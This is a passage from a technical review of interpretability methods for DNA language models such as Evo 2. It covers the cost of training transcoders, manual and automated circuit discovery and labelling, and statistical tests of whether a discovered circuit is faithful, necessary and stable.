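Training a CLT takes less computation than these sizes suggest, at about six operations per weight and token. For the 7B model's CLT and 1 billion bases, the amount used to train the published SAE, the total is 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or 250 H100-hours at half of peak speed. The 40B model's CLT would need about 2,400 H100-hours. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 H100-hours for a CLT on a text model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 on one with 9 billion. Their estimates assume more features and, for the larger model, more tokens.

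Actual training is slower. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used the open-source library *CLT-Forge* to train a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. By the same calculation, this CLT has about 20 billion weights and should have taken 20 GPU-hours. If training a CLT for Evo 2 7B exceeded its calculated time by the same factor, it would take about 1,700 GPU-hours.

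Memory is a bigger problem. A standard training setup uses about 16 bytes per weight, for the weight itself, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages. The 7B model's CLT would need 1.2 terabytes, or at least 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The 40B model's CLT would need more than 140 H100s. CLT-Forge splits the features across GPUs, so each GPU stores only part of the CLT, and then adds up the GPUs' partial outputs. Ameisen and colleagues use the same approach and warn that CLTs need much more network traffic than per-layer transcoders, so communication between the GPUs can become the bottleneck.

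The training data, which are the inputs and outputs of every MLP, also take up space. Storing them is faster than recomputing them if training uses them repeatedly. For the Llama model, Draye and colleagues reduced the stored data from about 20 terabytes to 4 by rounding the numbers to eight bits and compressing them. Evo 2 7B would need about 270 terabytes before compression and 50 after, scaling for its width, number of layers and 1 billion bases. The rounding adds a 12.5% reconstruction error, which could obscure weak features.

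### What researchers can save

The cheapest way to shrink the problem is to shorten the DNA:

| Saving | Effect for Evo 2 7B | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 512-base window | 16 times fewer nodes, about 256 times fewer possible edges | evidence from further away |
| Per-layer transcoders | 4.3 billion decoder weights | single features for properties that last across layers |
| Shared maps between layers | 12.6 billion decoder weights | each feature's freedom to affect each later layer differently |
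| Decoders of rank 512 | 10.0 billion decoder weights | most of the directions in which features can write |

Before using a short window, researchers should check that shortening it barely changes the variant effect score. A splice-site variant may pass this test, but a stop codon in a ciliate gene would not. Transcoders trained on shorter sequences could also miss features, as the SAEs did in *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*.

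Per-layer transcoders are the best-tested way to reduce the number of weights. In the protein models, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) had a large advantage on only one of five tasks, so using per-layer transcoders instead may reduce performance only slightly. On text, however, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs matched or outperformed per-layer transcoders for the same training compute, because they needed fewer features in total.

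Ameisen and colleagues also suggested shared maps but did not test them. Each feature would have one decoder vector for its own layer, and a matrix shared by all features would convert that vector for each later layer. Low-rank decoders instead build each large decoder matrix from two thin ones. At rank 512, all of a layer's features together could write to only 512 of the 4,096 dimensions of each MLP output.

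CLT-Forge saves computation by looking up only the decoder vectors of active features, but this helps only when few features are active in a large dictionary. When the dictionary had eight times as many features as the residual stream had dimensions, the method was faster only with fewer than about 20 active features. If the same limit applies to Evo 2, the method would not be faster for a dictionary of 32,768 features with 64 active.

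Researchers may be able to trace Evo 2's later MLPs without a transcoder. According to Brixi and colleagues, only the first layer uses an activation function, so each hidden unit in later MLPs is the product of two linear functions of the residual stream. As with the Hyena gates, researchers could expand this product into pairs of SAE features and calculate each pair's effect from the weights. With 64 active features, there would be 4,096 ordered pairs per position. The pairs would describe the MLP itself rather than an approximation, but they would be harder to interpret than connections between single features.

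Researchers can also save computation by leaving part of the network unexplained. *Failure by Interference* did this in its study of balanced parentheses, searching only for attention heads and keeping every MLP in the circuit. An equivalent search in Evo 2 could cover the attention and Hyena layers. It would show how information moves, but not how the MLPs combine a GT with an open exon.

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, reduces the computation needed for every later step. Arc Institute describes Evo2HiC, a distilled version of Evo 2 that needs 500 times less time and memory. Its developers used data on how DNA folds to guide the training, so it preserves what matters for folding and may lose other abilities. Even where its outputs match Evo 2's, its mechanism may differ. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026), researchers kept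 20 attention heads of a text model and converted the other 492 to recurrent heads. Eleven of the 20 proved critical for retrieval, compared with 5 of the 492. The researchers had chosen the 20 for their role in retrieval, so their design partly explains where the mechanism is located in the distilled model.

The 1B version of Evo 2 is a more natural small target, because it has the same kinds of layer and was trained directly on DNA. Its CLT would have about half as many weights as the one Draye and colleagues trained on a single eight-GPU machine. At the speed they achieved, training on 1 billion bases would take a little over a day. But the larger versions may have mechanisms it lacks. For example, Brixi and colleagues found that deletions in two classes of small RNA genes change the 40B model's scores more than the 7B model's.

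## How much of the work is done by hand, and what can be automated?

Finding a circuit takes human work as well as computing power. Researchers have to decide what to look for and interpret the result, and a faster GPU does little to speed up either task.

### Seven decisions in one analysis

Explaining the invented splice-site variant would take at least seven decisions:

1. **Choosing the behaviour.** The target could be the whole score of −5.65, the changed base's share of it, or the share of the bases that follow.
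2. **Writing counterfactuals.** Breaking the GT and destroying the start of the exon lead to different components.
3. **Setting thresholds.** The researcher decides which effects are too small to keep, how far to prune a graph and how faithful a circuit must be.
4. **Naming features.** A feature active on the last base of an exon might mean "exon ends here" or just "a G is likely next".
5. **Grouping nodes.** Five features for similar splice motifs could count as one step or as five.
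6. **Stating a mechanism.** Someone has to turn the graph into a claim, for example that the model accepts a GT only if an exon is open.
7. **Designing the test.** The claim has to predict the result of an experiment, such as what happens to the score when the start of the exon is missing.

Mistakes in the early decisions are hard to notice later. For example, the promoter counterfactual in *MINTS* changed GC content along with the motif. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) lists sensitivity to the setup and contrasting inputs as a drawback of circuit discovery. Naming and grouping carry a different risk, because a researcher who already knows an experiment's result can adjust the labels to fit it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

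### Hours per graph

The same paper, published in March 2025, applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku and is the main source for how long the work takes. A trained reader could sometimes spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes, and the overall picture usually became clear within one to two hours. Validation could take longer. In a summary from the same month, Anthropic put the effort at "a few hours" per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words.

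The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each satisfying account took four to eight hours, including the failures but not validation. Even within a single behaviour, the method did not always succeed. The researchers found features for planned rhyme words in about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned the rhymes or the transcoder had failed to capture the features.

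Newer figures are scarce. Two papers from 2026 still say that reading one graph takes one to two hours, but both take the number from Anthropic's 2025 work. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had human experts annotate the circuits of Gemma-3-4B, which takes images and text as input, because they considered human annotation the most accurate option.

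Reading one graph for each of the 3,893 BRCA1 variants, at one to two hours per graph, would take 3,900 to 7,800 hours, or two to four years of full-time work. Each graph also covers only one input. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an execution trace, because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. To learn how Evo 2 handles splice sites, a researcher would have to compare many graphs and find what they share.

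Some graphs would still fail even if they could be read faster. The same researchers report that error nodes often block the path they want to follow, and no labelling tool can recover what the transcoder missed.

### What is different about DNA

Labels for DNA features usually come from annotations, which are incomplete. In Kendiukhov's exhaustive map of one Geneformer layer, 46% of the features matched no known biology, even though that model takes gene names as input rather than bases.

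An unlabelled feature in a DNA model could be an artefact of the dictionary, a mixture of unrelated patterns or a real element that biologists have not catalogued. Researchers could narrow this down by checking whether the feature reappears in a second dictionary trained from a different starting point, whether it is active on matching sequence in related species, and whether removing it changes the model's predictions. A feature that passes all three checks is worth a laboratory experiment. Most unlabelled features probably won't get one, so part of any large DNA circuit is likely to remain unlabelled.

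DNA is easier to work with than text in other ways, because a program can generate mutated sequences. An 8,192-base window has 24,576 possible single-base substitutions. Scoring all of them would take about an hour and a half on one GPU, at the estimated 0.21 seconds per run for Evo 2 7B. Databases such as ClinVar and experiments such as the one on BRCA1 also supply thousands of natural counterfactuals with known biological effects. Researchers who study text models usually have to write their own counterfactuals.

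### Automating the search

Once a researcher has chosen the behaviour, the counterfactuals and a measure of the output, an algorithm can search for the circuit. ACDC, published in 2023, was an early method for this. It treats the model as a graph whose edges connect each component to all the later ones that read its output, and removes edges one at a time:

1. Start with the full graph and work backwards from the output.
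2. Replace the signal on one edge with its value from the counterfactual run.
3. Measure the change in the output. If it is below the threshold, leave the edge out for good.
4. Go on to the next edge until every edge has had its turn.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, including all five component types that researchers had previously found by hand.

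The order of removal can affect the result. In the invented example, two heads carry the open-exon signal, and either one is enough. ACDC would remove whichever head it tests first, because the output does not change, and keep the other, which is then essential. The resulting circuit works but does not show that the model has a backup.

ACDC also needs at least one run of the model per edge. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a text model for programming. Edge attribution patching avoids these runs by applying the gradient estimate from attribution patching to edges. If $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ on the original sequence, $\tilde{y}_j$ its output on the counterfactual and $x_i$ the input of component $i$, the score of the edge between them is

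$$(\tilde{y}_j - y_j) \cdot \nabla_{x_i} M.$$

The researcher then chooses how many of the top-ranked edges to keep. On the MIB benchmark, the version with integrated gradients was generally the strongest automated method. However, it scores each edge separately, so the ranking does not depend on which other edges are in the circuit.

Learned masks do take this into account. Bhaskar and colleagues give every edge a number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1 that mixes the original signal with the counterfactual one:

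$$x_i = \sum_{j<i} \left( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \right).$$

If a signal is 3.0 on the original sequence and 1.0 on the counterfactual, a mask of 0.75 passes on 2.5. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the masks. The training objective favours masks that preserve the model's predictions and penalises the number of open edges. At the end, masks above a cutoff such as 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0.

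On a varied set of sentences like the one about John and Mary, this method found circuits in GPT-2 small that were as faithful as the next-best method's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. It also recovered the exact circuits of two small networks that researchers had compiled from known programs. The team then traced how CodeLlama-13B evaluates logical expressions, once with worked examples in the prompt and once with instructions. Each circuit kept about 0.04% of the model's edges, which still leaves roughly 1,500 for someone to interpret.

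Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, remove another manual step. Their method, ACC++, needs no counterfactuals and no transcoders. It takes the activations from a single forward pass and asks why attention heads attend where they do:

1. Choose a head that directly affects the output, and a pair of positions between which it moves information.
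2. Split the residual stream at the receiving position into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Split the head's query–key matrix into separate directions by singular value decomposition. Each pairing of a component with a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Remove candidates from the attention calculation, most important first, until the head's attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.
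5. Do the same for the sending position, and then for the earlier heads that sent the signals.

On sentences like the one about John and Mary, the circuits averaged 154 edges in GPT-2 small and 215 in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 639 and 7,086 for the method's predecessor. A language model then tried to describe each signal, and its description passed a statistical test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma. The test is lenient, since a description only has to fit the signal's strongest examples reliably more often than random ones. The largest of the three models had the lowest share, but the models differ in more than size. ACC++ explains only attention, so an MLP can appear as the source of a signal without an explanation of how it computed that signal.

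| Method | Runs of the model | Counterfactuals needed | Largest text model in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | at least one per edge | yes | GPT-2 small (0.1 billion parameters) |
| Attribution patching | two forward, one backward | yes | 9 billion, for components rather than edges |
| Learned masks | a full training process | yes | CodeLlama-13B |
| ACC++ | one forward | no | Gemma-2 2B |

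*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) analysed a much larger model with more manual work. The model was Chinchilla, a text model with 70 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the largest Evo 2. The paper examined how Chinchilla gets from the correct answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions. Activation patching and inspecting attention patterns worked at that size, and led to a small set of attention heads and MLPs. Interpreting the heads was harder than finding them. Some seemed to represent an answer's place in the list, but this explanation held only partly when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random ones.

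### Automating the labels

Automatic labeling usually involves showing a language model the passages that activate a feature most and asking what they have in common. A second model then predicts from the label alone where the feature will be active, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

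The gap between automatic and expert descriptions has since narrowed. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two on eight groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Automatic descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77 on average, and an expert's scored 0.78. When describing a group's effect on the output, the automatic descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's scored 0.65. The comparison somewhat favours the automatic descriptions, because the researchers generated 20 for each group and kept the one with the best score.

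Agents go further by testing a label and revising it. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called DAFI that writes inputs that should activate a feature and similar ones that should not. It also amplifies the feature and records which words become more likely. If the results contradict the label, the agent changes the label or runs another experiment, for up to ten rounds. On 100 features from Gemma-2-2B, its labels scored 91.4% for what activates a feature, against 78.3% for an earlier agent. For the feature's effect on the output, they scored 66.7%, against 27.8% for a simpler method. Another language model did part of the scoring, but on 40 features two human experts agreed with its judgments of how the activating inputs relate to the effect on the output in 95.0% and 92.5% of cases.

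DAFI also found that, among features with reliable descriptions of both their activating inputs and their effects, the two differed in meaning for 70.7%.

The agent used about 758,000 language-model tokens per feature. At that rate, labelling all 32,768 features in Evo 2's published dictionary would take about 25 billion tokens, and labelling one such dictionary for each of the 32 layers would take nearly 800 billion. Labelling only the features that appear in a graph would take fewer tokens.

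*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to label simple features without the labelling model. WeightLens compares a transcoder feature's encoder vector with the vectors of all input tokens and with earlier features, then runs the best candidates through the model to confirm that they activate the feature. This works for features that respond to particular tokens in any context. For the rest, CircuitLens finds which earlier tokens contributed through attention heads and hides everything else before a language model writes the label. Without this step, labels can be as vague as "variety of words on variety of topics".

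### Automating the grouping

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried the simplest approach in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, giving the feature descriptions to GPT-5 mini, a small language model, and asking it to sort them into groups. The model forms groups from the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and then merges or drops groups. This costs about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 for one of about 585.

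The researchers compared the automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs. A second language model had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to a group. It succeeded 67% of the time for human groups and 81% to 93% for automatic ones. But the test uses descriptions, as did the method that built the automatic groups, so a person who groups features by their shared connections in the graph would score worse without necessarily being wrong. On a test with text passages, the human and automatic groups did about equally well.

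The method was also good at finding a known intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first identify Texas. In 97 of 100 such prompts, GPT-5 mini formed a group for the intermediate place. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure. The pipeline ignores each feature's layer, position and connections, which a human reader would use.

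Arora and colleagues group neurons by what they do in the graph. For each neuron, one list of numbers records how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activity, and another records how much the neuron contributes to each possible output. Neurons with similar lists go into the same group, and a language model then describes the group. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" group lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. The researchers still set the number of groups by hand. They ran the method mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the analyses on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the largest model in any of these grouping studies.

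Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use fixed rules to group the features in an attribution graph. A language model writes four or five short probe prompts about the concepts in each graph, and the rules assign features to groups by where they are active on these prompts. A researcher can check which rule put each feature in its group. On the Dallas prompt, the method placed 458 features in eight groups, while a published human annotation had placed 21 in five.

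To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for another state and amplified those for Texas. The answer changed to Austin for 40 of the 49 other states with the automatic Texas groups and for 38 with the human ones. Random features never worked. Only the Texas graph was annotated by hand, so the groups for the other state were automatic in both cases and the comparison tests only the Texas half of each swap. The success rate also varied widely by subject, from 78% for book authors and 73% across all pairs of states to 42% for company founders and 19% for painters.

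### What could move to DNA models now

The search algorithms are the easiest part to transfer to genomic models. Edge attribution patching and learned masks should work on attention-based DNA models such as Nucleotide Transformer with little change. They could also run on Evo 2 if each attention layer, Hyena layer and MLP is treated as one component. The 7B version then has only 2,145 edges, so even ACDC would take about seven and a half minutes per pair of sequences, or 63 hours for 500 pairs. The resulting circuit would show which layers pass information to each other, but a whole Hyena layer is a coarse unit. It has no heads to divide it into, and treating each of its 4,096 channels separately would produce a huge number of edges. Groups of channels that share a filter are a natural compromise, though nobody appears to have tested them as circuit units.

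ACC++ could explain the five attention layers of Evo 2 7B, but it would need a new part to handle the Hyena layers, which have no single attention weight that falls below a threshold when a signal disappears.

A program could write most of the counterfactuals. Given a gene annotation, it could break a splice site, keep the GC content the same and check that no new stop codon appears. The researcher would still have to decide which property to remove.

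Automatic labelling needs evidence other than raw DNA, which is about as hard for a language model to interpret as for a human reader. The model could instead use matches to annotations and motif tables, as *Interpreting Attention Mechanisms in Genomic Transformer Models* did with GPT-4 for attention heads. DAFI's cycle of testing and revising labels would suit DNA well, since a label such as "CTCF motif" implies exactly which sequences should activate the feature and which near misses should not. DAFI tries every token in a short template, but Evo 2 reads only four letters, so the agent would have to try short sequences instead. There are 4,096 sequences of six bases and about a million of ten. This search would miss features that depend on distant sequence. The four-letter alphabet also limits WeightLens, because comparing a feature with so few inputs reveals little.

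A feature's effect on the output is also harder to describe in a genomic model than in a text model. A feature that promotes "Austin" is easy to name, but one that promotes the base G could be involved in almost anything. A useful label would have to describe the feature's effect on many following bases, or on the variant effect score.

The grouping methods all start from a graph, so they can't be used on a DNA model until someone builds one for it. Once a graph exists, Arora and colleagues' approach is the most promising because it compares numbers and needs no labels. Patel and colleagues' pipeline depends entirely on good descriptions. Birardi and Paulo's probes would become short designed sequences, but their rules rely on the distinction between content words and words such as "is" and "the", and DNA has no such distinction.

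Researchers using the published tools in this group must still choose which behaviour to explain, decide whether an unlabelled feature is noise or unknown biology, and turn a graph into a mechanism and a test that could refute it. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues listed automating this whole process as an open question. Patel and colleagues took a small step towards it by having a language model rate how interesting 1,000 automatically grouped graphs were. They reviewed the top ten and found two worth reporting.

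General-purpose agents may do more than these specialised tools. Liu and colleagues also had Claude Code, a general coding agent, label 25 features. Without a spending limit, it roughly matched DAFI at describing what activates a feature and how that connects to the feature's output, and scored 54.8% on the output itself, but it used about 18 times as many tokens. Such an agent could propose a mechanism for a splice-site prediction and write the code to test it on mutated sequences. None of these studies measured how often such a mechanism would be right.

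## How can a discovered circuit be shown to be right?

A circuit can accurately describe how a model makes a prediction without matching the biological mechanism. Suppose a model predicts where a protein binds to DNA. The protein recognises a GC-rich motif, and most of its binding sites lie in GC-rich regions. A researcher finds a circuit that counts the Gs and Cs within 200 bases and raises the prediction when the total is high. The circuit alone preserves 95% of the model's behaviour, and removing it destroys the prediction, so it describes the model well. But in the cell, the protein would not bind to a stretch of DNA with the same GC content but no motif.

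Conversely, a graph that resembles textbook biology may describe a computation that the model doesn't perform. Researchers therefore need to check the circuit against the model by intervening on the network, and check the model against the cell with laboratory measurements.

### Sufficient, necessary and minimal

A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour remains when only the circuit is intact, and faithfulness measures this. A circuit is necessary if the behaviour disappears when researchers remove only the circuit. The whole network passes both tests, so a useful circuit must also be minimal, with no superfluous parts.

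Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these ideas into three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on random inputs, the circuit should do better than the full model about half the time and worse about half the time.
- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the rest of the network's score on an input should reveal nothing about the full model's score on it.
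- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should change the output more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

The tests covered two circuits that researchers had built into a model's weights and four they had discovered in text models. The built-in circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed the tests of independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for the John and Mary sentences and for choosing a later year failed all three. In two of the discovered circuits, removing 20% of the edges made little difference.

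Passing these tests is limited evidence that a circuit is right. Each test assumes that the circuit has the ideal property and rejects that assumption only if there is enough evidence against it, so a poor circuit can pass if there are too few inputs. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but not by how much. A circuit that scores far above the model on half the inputs and below it on the other half would pass.

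Shi and colleagues therefore also compared the discovered circuits with random ones and found that they were far from random. This is a weak test, but it guards against reading meaning into a score that almost any subset of the network would reach.

Tests of necessity also need a control, because removing a part that the model uses for everything will destroy the behaviour under study too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports this problem in text models. Circuits made of whole components passed necessity tests, but removing them damaged other tasks as much as the task they were meant to explain. Circuits made of neurons were more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred across examples of the same task.

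### The score depends on the ablation

Researchers test a circuit by replacing everything outside it with other values. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in designing such a test: the size of the units, whether to replace a unit's whole output or single connections, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to alter the circuit or the rest of the network. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

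The replacement value alone can decide whether a circuit passes. Take the invented splice site again, where the log-probability of the next 100 bases is −120 on the intact sequence and −123 on the counterfactual. Suppose the circuit leaves out one component, which adds 1.5 to the log-probability on the intact sequence, 1.2 on the counterfactual and 1.4 on average across many splice sites. If its contribution simply adds to the others and the baseline stays at −123, the same circuit gets three scores:

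| Replacement value | Log-probability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| average over splice sites | −120.1 | 0.97 |
| value from the counterfactual | −120.3 | 0.90 |
| zero | −121.5 | 0.50 |

At the usual 85% threshold, the circuit passes twice and fails once. All three scores are correct. Zeroing also removes constant signals, such as "this is human DNA", which the other two values leave in place. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit, so a claim about a circuit should name the ablation used.

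Whether researchers cut individual connections or whole outputs can matter even more. A circuit may include only one of an attention head's outgoing connections, yet many tests keep all of them intact. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Two circuits for one behaviour

Even a strict test may not single out one circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used learned masks to search GPT-2 for circuits, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. On the John and Mary task, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each chose the right name every time when the rest of the network was zeroed, and removing either one left the network no better than guessing. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in at least one of them.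 Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

Across 20 searches, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Without the penalty, 20 of 6,560 edges appeared in every circuit. In eight other tasks, the circuits had at most about 1% of their edges in common.

Chen and colleagues then looked for a core within the 11 shared edges. They found a path of three edges, from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, that by itself gave the right name 86.7% of the time. Cutting any one of the three edges in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. This is puzzling because cutting one edge already breaks the path. When the researchers treated the two orders of names as separate tasks, they also found working circuits for each that used none of the three edges.

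They conclude that a model holds many valid mechanisms for one task, all active in normal operation. There is strong evidence that many circuits are sufficient, but weaker evidence that the intact model relies on each of them. A search over 32,000 edges might assemble a route that works when everything else is zeroed but contributes little in the full model. The test was also lenient, since a circuit only had to rank one name above another.

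In the necessity test, removing the first circuit makes the model fail, even though more than 92% of the second circuit's edges remain. Either the few shared edges are essential, or the second circuit doesn't work when the rest of the network is active. If both circuits contain the three-edge path, cutting that path could explain the failure by itself, and the test would provide little evidence about the other thousand edges.

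Circuits overlap more when the training target is stricter. With one mask-training method, the least similar pair of circuits for the John and Mary task overlapped by 6% when training rewarded only the right name, and by 34% when it rewarded matching the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. The type of ablation also affects overlap. When the search algorithm ACDC used counterfactual values for ablation, 29% of all the edges it found appeared in every run. When it used zeros, only 4% did, and the circuits were six times as large.

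### Unstable estimates

Circuits can also differ because the data are noisy. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an average from a poll. They repeated circuit discovery on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, drawing examples with replacement, and compared the results with the Jaccard index:

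$$J = \frac{\text{edges in both circuits}}{\text{edges in either circuit}}.$$

Agreement between circuits averaged 0.56 across three text models and three tasks, which is about the score two 100-edge circuits would get if they shared 72 edges. Agreement was higher with new datasets of the same kind (0.79) and with paraphrased prompts (0.80). Circuits from the two Llama models, with about 1 billion parameters, varied more than those from GPT-2 small. This suggests that circuits from larger models may vary even more, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

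Part of the variation is real and does not come from estimating effects with gradients. The exact effects of single edges in GPT-2 small still varied between inputs, often by about half their average. The gradient estimates varied more, often by more than their average. Changing the method could cause even more variation. In one Llama model, one choice of settings gave a circuit for the later-year task with an overlap of only 0.086 with a typical circuit.

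Méloux and colleagues suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. They separate instability from the problem Chen and colleagues describe, in which several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. More data would reduce sampling noise, but no amount of data would distinguish between those circuits.

### Shared function and stable cores

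Different circuits may carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia text models for a copying task, using rare words for some and common words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but each worked on the words it was not built for. In the four models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

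The researchers also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by direct ablation that six of the models used different components for the two rules. The method found a different circuit for each rule in these models, and this time neither circuit worked on the other's inputs.

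*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) got a less reassuring result when it varied analytic choices such as the ablation, the measure of success and the size threshold. Circuits of a given size were more stable than random ones, with an instability of 0.27 against 0.42. But their functions agreed barely more than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The two results are compatible if circuits share a function when only the inputs change but differ in function when the discovery method changes too.

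Another approach is to keep only the parts that recur, as Pomerants and colleagues did for protein repeats. *CIRCUS* (2026) sorts edges into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear under different settings. In image models, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of runs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) keeps only components that are selected often enough under random changes to the data, which raised the overlap between runs above 0.95.

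A stable circuit can still be wrong. If every counterfactual changes GC content along with the motif, every run may find the same circuit for GC content. Filtering components by how often they appear across runs can also discard real parts of the circuit. If each run keeps only one of two interchangeable heads, chosen at random, each head appears in about half the runs, and an 80% threshold removes both. Researchers should therefore test the stable core for sufficiency too, since it may score lower than the circuits it came from.

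### Tests with a known answer

Testing a method on a model with a planted mechanism avoids some of this uncertainty. In a network compiled from a known program, like the two on which learned masks succeeded, researchers know every connection the right circuit should contain. But such networks are much tidier than trained ones, so success on them is a minimum requirement for a method.

Training a model on data that follow a planted rule is more realistic. For DNA, the data could be artificial sequences in which intron-like bases follow a GT only if an exon-start motif occurs 50 to 300 bases earlier. Researchers could train a small network with Hyena and attention layers on these sequences, then test whether their tools recover the rule. They would first have to confirm that the network uses the rule, as in the two-cue experiment, because training on such data doesn't guarantee that the network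 learns it.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods on standard tasks and models. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model represents a particular variable. Nobody knows the right circuit in an ordinary language model, so the circuit track measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and combines the results. A method can therefore rank highly by finding small, sufficient circuits without finding the one the model relies on. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in the shared task.

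A method that ranks high on the benchmark may do poorly on a new task. Attribution patching with integrated gradients does best on the benchmark, but in the copying task of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of models with more than 160 million parameters. ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* also tested attribution graphs against a known mechanism. It applied a cross-layer transcoder to GPT-2 small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that lower the probability of years before the one in the prompt and raise the probability of later ones.

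The graph recovered the broad outline. Many features led from the "11" to the position of the answer, and some of the most influential ones promoted larger numbers. Goodfire also found features missing from the earlier work, including one that promotes even numbers after odd ones. But the comparison was less clear in the new features. The top-ranked one promoted numbers above 60 almost regardless of the year in the prompt, so it could promote 62 even when the input year was 90. Another had an effect only when the input year was 11, which is more like an entry in a lookup table than a general rule.

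Goodfire built the graph from one prompt, and features chosen across many prompts might look more like the known neurons. Goodfire also picked the clearest features by hand and did not group similar ones. The published circuit for this task is not a fully reliable reference either, since it failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests. Where the graph and the published circuit differ, either could be incomplete.

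### The case against anecdotes in genomics

All these tests concern the model. On the link to biology, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) argue in *Position* that genomics relies too heavily on a few attractive examples. They used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025, and one of them checked 100 results by hand, with 98% agreement. Of the papers, 86% used only one interpretation method, nearly half relied on visual inspection, and only 2.81% included laboratory experiments to check the interpretation. Most reported one to three successes without mentioning failures. The search terms included "attention mechanism" and "protein", so the sample extends well beyond studies of DNA models.

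In its own audit, the team trained three DNA models to predict the binding of five transcription factors and applied five methods that score each input base. The highest average rank correlation between any two methods was 0.37. The two most similar lists of the top 20 bases had a Jaccard index of 0.49, or about 13 shared bases.

They then compared the highest-scoring stretch of each sequence with the known binding site. In one model, the typical overlap was above 0.5 for CTCF, which has a long, distinctive motif. It was between 0.2 and 0.4 for GATA1 and for MAX, although the team had chosen MAX as an easy case. For SP1, which binds GC-rich DNA, and TBP, which binds AT-rich DNA, it was close to zero for most sequences.

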